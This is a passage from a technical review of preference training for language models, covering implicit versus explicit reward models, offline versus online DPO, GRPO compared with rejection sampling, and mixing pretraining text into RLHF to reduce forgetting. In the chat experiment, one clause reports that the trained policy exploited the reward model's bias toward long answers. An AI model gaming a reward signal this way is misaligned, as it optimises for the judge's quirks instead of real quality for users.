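In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue against one version of this explanation. They call a policy's DPO score an implicit reward model, to distinguish it from an explicit reward model, which has its own output layer. Implicit reward models are usually less accurate, but the paper argues that this is not because they have to learn to write good answers as well as judge them.

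They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is generally believed to be hard. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained as an implicit reward model told correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time on new networks, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model. The implicit model generated no correct routes, even for the networks it had trained on.

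A policy can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one and still rarely generate a correct answer. It can score every correct answer at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one while raising the total probability of correct answers by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$, which is 7.4 for $\delta=1$ and $\beta=0.5$. If the starting model finds a correct route once in a million attempts, the trained policy may still find one only about seven times in a million.

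Razin and colleagues instead point to the implicit reward model's dependence on particular words. It scores an answer by the probabilities of the exact tokens, so training it to prefer one answer may not raise the score of a paraphrase, and may even lower it. In tests with six language models, implicit reward models did worse than explicit ones on paraphrased and translated answers, but as well or better when the subject changed to maths or code.

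This rules out the idea that a policy must learn to write correct answers before it can judge them, but not the broader claim of Swamy and colleagues that a separate judge makes a good policy easier to find. The graph experiment is an extreme case of what Tang and colleagues saw, where offline training produced a policy that classified well but wrote poorly.

### Using the reward model without new samples

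If the separate judge is the main advantage of online training, offline training should be able to borrow it. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, tried this with a method called DP3O. They first train an explicit preference model on the stored pairs. It then estimates the probability $\hat p$ that the labelled winner of each pair really is better, and the policy trains towards a mixture of that estimate and the original label:

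$$q = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[q\log p_\theta + (1-q)\log(1-p_\theta)\big]$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the policy's own DPO scores give to the labelled winner. Setting $\alpha=1$ gives ordinary DPO. If the preference model considers a pair nearly even, with $\hat p=0.6$, and $\alpha=0.5$, the target is 0.8. The policy then learns less from a comparison that could easily have gone the other way.

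In the main test, a larger model supplied the preferences for a set of Anthropic dialogues, and the policies were Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters. The online method was iterative DPO, with three rounds of sampling, labelling and training. Average win rates were 63.3% for DPO, 68.0% for DP3O and 72.7% for iterative DPO. DP3O therefore closed half the gap without sampling any new answers, and it trained in 1.55 hours, compared with 2.67 for iterative DPO. The remaining difference of 4.7 points is as large as DP3O's gain over DPO, although the paper calls DP3O and iterative DPO comparable.

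Two further results support the role of the explicit model. Using an implicit model instead as the source of $\hat p$ produced worse policies. When the researchers flipped preference labels at random, the implicit model could memorise the false labels, but an explicit model built on the same network could not. This would be expected if an explicit model tends to learn simple rules, as Swamy and colleagues suppose.

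The setting favours explicit models because the artificial preferences followed the same Bradley–Terry formula that the preference model uses. Human preferences may not follow that formula. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, a theoretical paper from 2025, finds that whether RLHF or DPO performs better depends on which of their modelling assumptions fail.

### How fresh the answers need to be

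In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues tested the value of fresh answers more directly. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO and varied how often they updated the copy of the model that generates answers to the latest parameters. Training is offline if this copy is never updated, since every answer then comes from the starting model, and fully online if it is updated after every step.

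They used an automatic checker for maths problems and a separately trained reward model, Athene-RM-8B, for chat prompts from WildChat. The table also includes GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an online method that compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. AlpacaEval figures are win rates judged by GPT-4o and adjusted for answer length.

| Training | Generator updated | MATH-500 accuracy | AlpacaEval win rate |
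|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4% | 32.0% |
| DPO | Never | 53.7% | 39.4% |
| DPO | Every 100 steps | 58.9% | Unstable |
| DPO | Every 10 steps | 57.2% | 61.1% |
| DPO | Every 5 steps | Not tested | 58.5% |
| DPO | Every step | 58.7% | 62.8% |
| GRPO | Every step | 58.1% | 59.1% |

The offline and online runs in this experiment used the same judge, and all the offline answers came from the starting model. Online training still did much better, which neither a better judge nor a mismatch between the data and the starting model can explain. The remaining difference is that later online updates used answers from a model that had already changed.

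The answers can be somewhat out of date, however. A delay of 100 steps did no harm in maths, and one of 10 steps made little difference in chat. These results agree with the small effect of light shuffling in the IPO experiments, and with Ziegler and colleagues' advice to collect labels in large batches. A delay also saves time, because separate machines can generate answers while training continues.

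The chat result depends on only 1,000 prompts, and the policy exploited the reward model's bias toward long answers. The length adjustment removes some of that effect. Online training on chat alone lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 47.4% to 35.0%, while training on maths and chat prompts together improved performance on both. Lanchantin and colleagues trained only one starting model, so the safe delay may differ for other models.

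The benefit of updated samples also fits the theory in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. In that paper's experiments, on-policy DPO improved steadily from round to round. But a model can only learn from answers it produces, so the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes online preference training mainly as reshaping existing behaviour.

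### Whether the online gain is really data selection

GRPO also in effect filters its training data, because the model learns only from problems that it sometimes solves and sometimes fails. If this filtering accounts for the gain, a simpler method trained on the same problems should do equally well.

In *Is It RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which samples answers and trains the model to imitate the correct ones. Both methods started from Qwen3-4B-Base and used an automatic check as the reward, so this experiment involves no human preferences. In each problem, the model has to take a range of whole numbers, apply a series of filters and calculations, such as keeping only the multiples of 7, and give one final number.

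Rejection sampling drew all 192 answers per prompt from the base model before training, while GRPO drew its answers from the current policy over 300 steps. Chaudhry used three sets of prompts. The first had 100 easy prompts and the second had 100 of mixed difficulty. The third contained the 73 mixed prompts that the base model had solved between one and seven times in eight attempts, which are the prompts GRPO can learn from.

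Before any training run, Chaudhry registered three hypotheses and the results that would refute them. A difference counted only if it exceeded twice the variation between random seeds and had the same sign on a harder set of problems.

| Hypothesis | Difference in accuracy on 300 test problems | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed prompts work better than easy ones for both methods | Rejection sampling +3.7 points, GRPO +4.4 points | Supported for rejection sampling, inconclusive for GRPO |
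| Using the selected prompts gives rejection sampling much of GRPO's advantage | −2.7 points compared with all the mixed prompts | Not supported |
| GRPO beats rejection sampling on the same selected prompts | +10.9 points | Supported |

Selecting the right problems was therefore not enough. After these results, Chaudhry added an experiment that ran rejection sampling in three rounds, each with answers from the latest model. This recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points. The other 7.7 could come from GRPO's more frequent sampling, its use of wrong answers as well as right ones, its higher learning rate or its larger number of samples.

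The tuning favoured rejection sampling, which had 27 trial runs while GRPO used one published recipe, but the data did not. Only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers to the mixed prompts were for hard problems, where GRPO gained most. Chaudhry notes that other studies found filtered imitation close to GRPO when it sampled from the current policy at every round, so the result is mainly evidence against sampling once from the base model. The 3.2-point gain is also not much larger than the 2.3-point change in scores when the same model ran on another machine.

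GRPO did not widen the range of problems the model could solve. With 64 attempts, the base model solved 98% of a sample of 100 test problems, and the GRPO models solved 96% to 97%. Online training taught the model to solve often what the base model solved only rarely, which is the sharpening that Yue and colleagues described.

### Which explanations remain

Better stored answers, larger models or a different loss alone explain little of the gap. There is stronger evidence that online training benefits from a separate reward model, which scores answers more accurately than the policy's own scores do, and from fresh samples, which let the reward model score what the policy currently writes. DP3O obtained part of the benefit from the reward model alone, and the Llama experiment showed that fresh samples helped when the reward model was the same.

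Swamy and colleagues built a dataset entirely from the SFT model's own summaries, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. An online round starting from the SFT model did no better than offline DPO, since the reward model was only relabelling summaries like those already in the dataset. An online round starting from the DPO policy still brought an improvement. Fresh samples therefore became useful once the policy had moved away from the stored data.

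No experiment has yet varied the source of the answers and the source of the labels together on human preferences. This would take four runs from one SFT model, combining stored or fresh answers with labels from either an explicit reward model or the policy's implicit one. Comparing the runs at several KL distances from the SFT model would show whether more accurate labels matter more near that model and fresh answers matter more further away.

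### When stored preferences are enough

The case for stored data is strongest when the starting model wrote the answers and training will not move the policy far from that model. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains research agents this way, since their long searches make online training expensive. The SFT model attempts each task several times, and DPO trains on about 21,000 pairs of its best and worst attempts. Very short answers may also need no fresh samples, as the results on two-word summaries suggest.

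Stored data can even work better when the preference labels are poor. Zhang, Zhou and Cai repeated their comparison after randomly flipping some of the labels. The table shows average win rates.

| Labels flipped | DPO | DP3O | Iterative DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 68.0% | 72.7% |
| 30% | 49.1% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| 45% | 37.6% | 39.9% | 11.3% |

With 30% of the labels flipped, iterative DPO still beat ordinary DPO but fell behind DP3O. With 45% flipped, iterative DPO made the policy much worse than the SFT model, because each round selected new answers using a reward model that had learned very little. The offline methods also got worse, but far less so.

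Real labelling errors are less random than this, and online training can optimize for a bias that labellers share. A developer who doubts the labels may therefore gain more from checking the reward model on new answers, or from collecting new human labels between rounds, than from sampling more often.

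## Experiments that keep offline data in the reinforcement learning stage

Developers can keep training a model on pretraining text or worked examples during reinforcement learning. They usually do this because tuning for reward can damage abilities the model gained in pretraining that the reward doesn't measure, such as translation. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax because it is a side effect of making a model behave as people want.

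### Pretraining text in InstructGPT

The best-known remedy comes from InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, tuned GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters on prompts from OpenAI's customers. RLHF lowered the models' scores on several standard benchmarks, so the team added a term to the objective:

$$J_{\text{RLHF}}(\theta) \;+\; \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{pre}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

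The first part, $J_{\text{RLHF}}(\theta)$, is the usual RLHF objective: the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy, which here is the SFT model. The second is the negative pretraining loss on text $z$ drawn at random from GPT-3's training data. The paper calls training with this second term PPO-ptx and training without it ($\gamma=0$) PPO.

The team used $\beta=0.02$ and $\gamma=27.8$ for all three model sizes. Each run used 256,000 generated answers and eight times as many pieces of pretraining text, which doubled the training time. With only four times as many pieces, the loss on pretraining text often rose during training despite the extra term.

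The table shows the 175-billion-parameter model's scores when the prompt included a few worked examples. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and HellaSwag tests common sense. All scores are out of 100.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Plain PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

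The added term in PPO-ptx recovered about three quarters of the lost performance on DROP and translation, and all of it on the other two benchmarks. It worked less well without examples in the prompt, where the DROP score fell from 27.5 to 13.1 with plain PPO and recovered only to 15.2 with PPO-ptx. A model with supervised fine-tuning alone scored 15.8, so reinforcement learning may not have caused most of that drop.

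A stronger KL penalty also holds the policy near an earlier model, but it did not fully reverse the losses on DROP and SQuADv2, and it sharply lowered the reward. Ouyang and colleagues tested this on the smallest model, using the pretrained GPT-3 as the reference and raising $\beta$ to as much as 2.0, a hundred times the normal value. The likely explanation is that the penalty applies only to the policy's answers to the training prompts, which cover far less of what the model could do than pretraining text does. More than 96% of the prompt data was English, for example, so the penalty would do little to preserve the model's French.

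The pretraining text mixed into PPO-ptx also contains material that a developer would not want the model to retain. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, plain PPO raised the 1.3-billion-parameter model's share of true and informative answers from 19% to 52%, but PPO-ptx raised it only to 29%. The gap was smaller for the largest model, which scored 69% with the pretraining text and 75% without it. The quality of pretraining data can therefore affect RLHF a second time if the developer reuses it in this stage. Ouyang and colleagues suggested filtering the text before mixing it in, but did not test this.

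### What the human ratings missed

Labellers rated the answers about the same with and without the pretraining term. Most of the customers' prompts asked for writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% involved classification or question answering. Such ratings provide little signal for training a reward model to penalise the loss of other skills.

The same limit applies to the paper's most famous result, that labellers preferred the answers of the tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The result shows that a base model can have abilities that ordinary users can't easily use, and that a little tuning helps those users more than a hundredfold increase in size. Tuning the largest model with PPO-ptx took less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain it.

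The small model scored 56% on HellaSwag against 79% for the large one, and 27.7 against 39.9 on translation, so the comparison doesn't show that pretraining matters little. It also didn't test the effect of pretraining data, because the models differed only in size and in whether they had been tuned.

### How much current models forget

InstructGPT is four years old, and later evidence suggests the problem has become milder. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert et al., 2026) compared nearly 30 pairs of models before and after a stage of further training. The pairs included Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 with their instruction-tuned versions, and reasoning models such as QwQ-32B and several that DeepSeek distilled from R1. The tests covered about 100 subjects and skills.

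The study counted individual questions, because an average can hide forgetting. A model that learns the name of one president and forgets another gets the same score as before. Let $F$ be the share of questions that a model answered correctly before the training and incorrectly afterwards. Some of these changes come from guessing, so the measure subtracts an estimate of them:

$$F_{\text{true}} = \max\Big(F - \frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}}),\; 0\Big)$$

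Here $a_{\text{pre}}$ and $a_{\text{post}}$ are the accuracies before and after, and $k$ is the number of answer options. Suppose a model scores 60% both times on questions with four options, but 15% of its answers go from right to wrong and another 15% from wrong to right. The formula subtracts 5.3 points from the 15% that went from right to wrong and gives 9.7% forgetting, although average accuracy stays the same.

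Harmon and colleagues call forgetting low if it is under 10% and high if it is over 20%. Instruction tuning and reasoning training from a base model mostly caused low to moderate forgetting, with more on questions about culture and general knowledge. Larger models usually forgot less. Overall, forgetting was far lower than expected from research on continual learning, which trains models on one task after another. The clearest exceptions were models trained on narrow data, such as OpenCodeReasoner, which forgot a great deal across many subjects.

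Even these figures may be too high. The formula assumes that guessing before and after training is independent, but a model will often have to guess on the same questions both times. Suppose a model reliably answers the same 47% of questions correctly before and after training, and makes new random guesses on the rest each time. It also scores 60%, and chance alone turns 10% of its answers from right to wrong. The formula subtracts only about half of that, leaving 4.7% counted as forgetting when there was none. Some models also gave the right answer in the wrong form, for example inside a piece of code. The researchers used a language model to catch such cases, which mainly reduced the outliers.

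They found no systematic difference between released models trained with SFT and those trained with reinforcement learning, whereas Bansal and colleagues found that SFT did more damage to general abilities. Bansal and colleagues' experiment is the better test of the training method because they ran both methods from the same checkpoints, while the released models also differed in their starting points and data. Among the released models, the breadth of the data seemed to matter more than the method.

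The study compares finished models, so it can't measure how much of the improvement since InstructGPT comes from precautions that developers already take, such as mixing general text into later stages. It does cast doubt on one alternative, merging, which averages the parameters of the models from before and after training. In earlier work, merging had reduced the alignment tax of RLHF. In the three cases that Harmon and colleagues examined, merging slightly improved a model whose parameters had changed by about 2% but seriously damaged one whose parameters had changed by about 20%.

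### One loss for every stage

PPO-ptx adds a pretraining loss to a reinforcement learning objective and needs a coefficient to balance them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, show that a single loss can serve as both. Their experiments use automatic checks rather than human preferences to give each answer a reward of 1 or 0.

Let $p_\theta(x)$ be the probability that the model answers prompt $x$ correctly. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises this probability, while the method here, called MaxRL, maximises its logarithm. The gradient is then

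$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x) = \frac{1}{p_\theta(x)}\sum_y r(x,y)\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta^+(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $\pi_\theta^+$ is the distribution of the model's own correct answers. Supervised fine-tuning would follow the same gradient if those answers were its examples. A correct answer can therefore go into the same batch as a web page or a worked solution, and one loss covers them all. Training in separate stages becomes the special case where each batch contains only one kind of data.

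The logarithm also changes how much each prompt counts. Under the ordinary objective, a prompt that the model solves half the time has 50 times the weight of one it solves 1% of the time. MaxRL weights them equally in theory, but in practice the system samples 16 answers per prompt and learns nothing from a prompt when all 16 fail. For the harder prompt, that happens about 85% of the time.

### Mixing compared with separate stages

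Song and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of general text, then on logic puzzles about which person lives on which floor. Worked solutions showed the reasoning steps for puzzles with six to nine people. Reinforcement learning then used puzzles that combined the same steps in new ways, and some runs also used larger puzzles. The staged version trained the model on the solutions between pretraining and reinforcement learning, while the mixed version used them in the last part of pretraining and again during reinforcement learning.

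After equal numbers of reinforcement learning updates, the best mixed runs were more accurate than the best staged run, including on puzzles with 12 people, which were larger than any in training. At equal total compute, mixing gave the best accuracy on puzzles like those in training only at the smallest and largest budgets, and separate stages did better in between. On the larger puzzles, mixing was ahead at nearly every budget. The paper is inconsistent about pass@16 on puzzles like those in training. The main text reports better results for separate stages, but an appendix reports better results for mixing at small and large budgets.

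The staged baseline was also harsh, because its middle stage contained no general text, which developers usually include in midtraining. In the staged recipe with the best final accuracy, this stage raised the loss on held-out pretraining text from 2.54 to 12.36, so the model lost most of its ability to predict ordinary text, while mixing left the loss at 2.54. The mixed approach also had more chances to do well, with five amounts of solutions tried during pretraining and five during reinforcement learning, against six staged recipes.

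In a separate test, the researchers added pretraining text to a reinforcement learning stage that already included worked solutions, using about one token of text for every ten tokens of solutions. The loss on held-out text fell in all eight comparisons, to within about 0.01 of its level after pretraining. General benchmark scores improved in seven of the eight, always by less than 0.7 points, but accuracy on the puzzles usually declined. The pretraining text could help only a little because the models had forgotten little by that point.

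### Preserving old knowledge or adding new

A second experiment used more realistic data. Song and colleagues pretrained and midtrained a model with 760 million parameters, then trained it on maths problems with reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, they mixed in text similar to the midtraining data, which was a blend of web pages, maths, code and reasoning. The table shows accuracy on maths, school science questions (SciQ), general knowledge (MMLU) and programming (HumanEval+), along with the change in loss on held-out midtraining text.

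| Training | Maths | SciQ | MMLU | HumanEval+ | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.2% | 51.0% | 37.0% | 12.0% | – |
| Reinforcement learning only | 24.8% | 50.2% | 37.1% | 15.2% | +0.074 |
| With 0.5% midtraining text | 24.3% | 62.0% | 40.0% | 12.0% | −0.087 |
| With 5% midtraining text | 23.9% | 65.1% | 40.8% | 10.9% | −0.147 |
| More midtraining, then reinforcement learning | 24.2% | 53.0% | 37.5% | 15.5% | +0.047 |

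Most of the gain that mixing brought on SciQ and MMLU must be new learning, although the paper describes it as retention. Reinforcement learning alone hardly lowered either score, and the mixed runs ended well above the starting model. The added text also removed the improvement in programming that training on maths had brought, but part of this loss was avoidable. Average accuracy on two programming tests was 18.9% when the share of midtraining text began at 2% and fell to zero halfway through, compared with 16.5% when it stayed at 0.5%.

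The mixed models were also better at learning a new skill afterwards, when all the models went through the same reinforcement learning on programming problems with no added text. The model that had trained with 5% midtraining text began behind the staged one and finished ahead, at 25.0% against 22.9% on HumanEval+. Feng and colleagues had found that early exposure to data makes it last through later fine-tuning, whereas here old data late in training helped the model learn a new skill faster.

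Song and colleagues also repeated the comparison with a KL penalty, using the model from before reinforcement learning as the reference. The strongest penalty they tried limited the rise in loss but substantially reduced accuracy on maths. No penalty matched the mixed runs on maths, MMLU, SciQ and held-out loss all at once, although the weaker penalties preserved more programming skill. This agrees with the InstructGPT result, which came from a different model and a different kind of reward. The comparison somewhat favours the mixed runs, though, because extra text can teach the model more, while a penalty can only keep it close to the reference model.

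### Which reason has the best support

Of the usual reasons for keeping offline data, preventing forgetting has the strongest evidence and is the only one that has been clearly tested on human preferences. InstructGPT used offline data to recover large losses on several benchmarks, with little drop in labellers' ratings. The benefit today depends on how much a model forgets under a given training recipe, which seems to be fairly little when the training data is broad.

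Another reason is that examples can supply good answers that sampling would not find. In the puzzle experiment, a model that had seen no worked solutions before reinforcement learning solved none of the test puzzles in 64 attempts at each, so it would have had almost nothing to reinforce. The evidence for continuing to show solutions during reinforcement learning is weaker. Showing more solutions generally helped on the larger puzzles, but a moderate amount was sometimes best on the others. These solutions demonstrated familiar steps, not the new combinations that earned rewards, so they may have helped by keeping the model from forgetting the steps. When Bansal and colleagues averaged SFT and reinforcement learning updates, the model was more likely to find a right answer when given many attempts, but less likely when given only one. Ordinary pretraining text, as in PPO-ptx, would rarely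 contain an answer to a user's prompt.

Offline data might also make training more stable. Ouyang and colleagues tried a range of learning rates on their two smaller models. Without pretraining text, every run with a learning rate above about 8 × 10⁻⁶ diverged, and runs with the text were less sensitive to the learning rate. This evidence is useful, but it comes from one algorithm on old models. Song and colleagues completed 12,000 updates without added text at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and reached about the same maths accuracy as in their mixed runs.

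The best way to balance the two kinds of data is also unsettled. With a single loss, the balance depends on the number of tokens from each source, while a separate term, like the one in PPO-ptx, has its own coefficient. In the puzzle experiments, each approach performed better in some comparisons, and the best coefficient varied from run to run. The single loss can in principle handle graded rewards, such as a reward model's scores rescaled to between 0 and 1, but Song and colleagues did not train a model that way.
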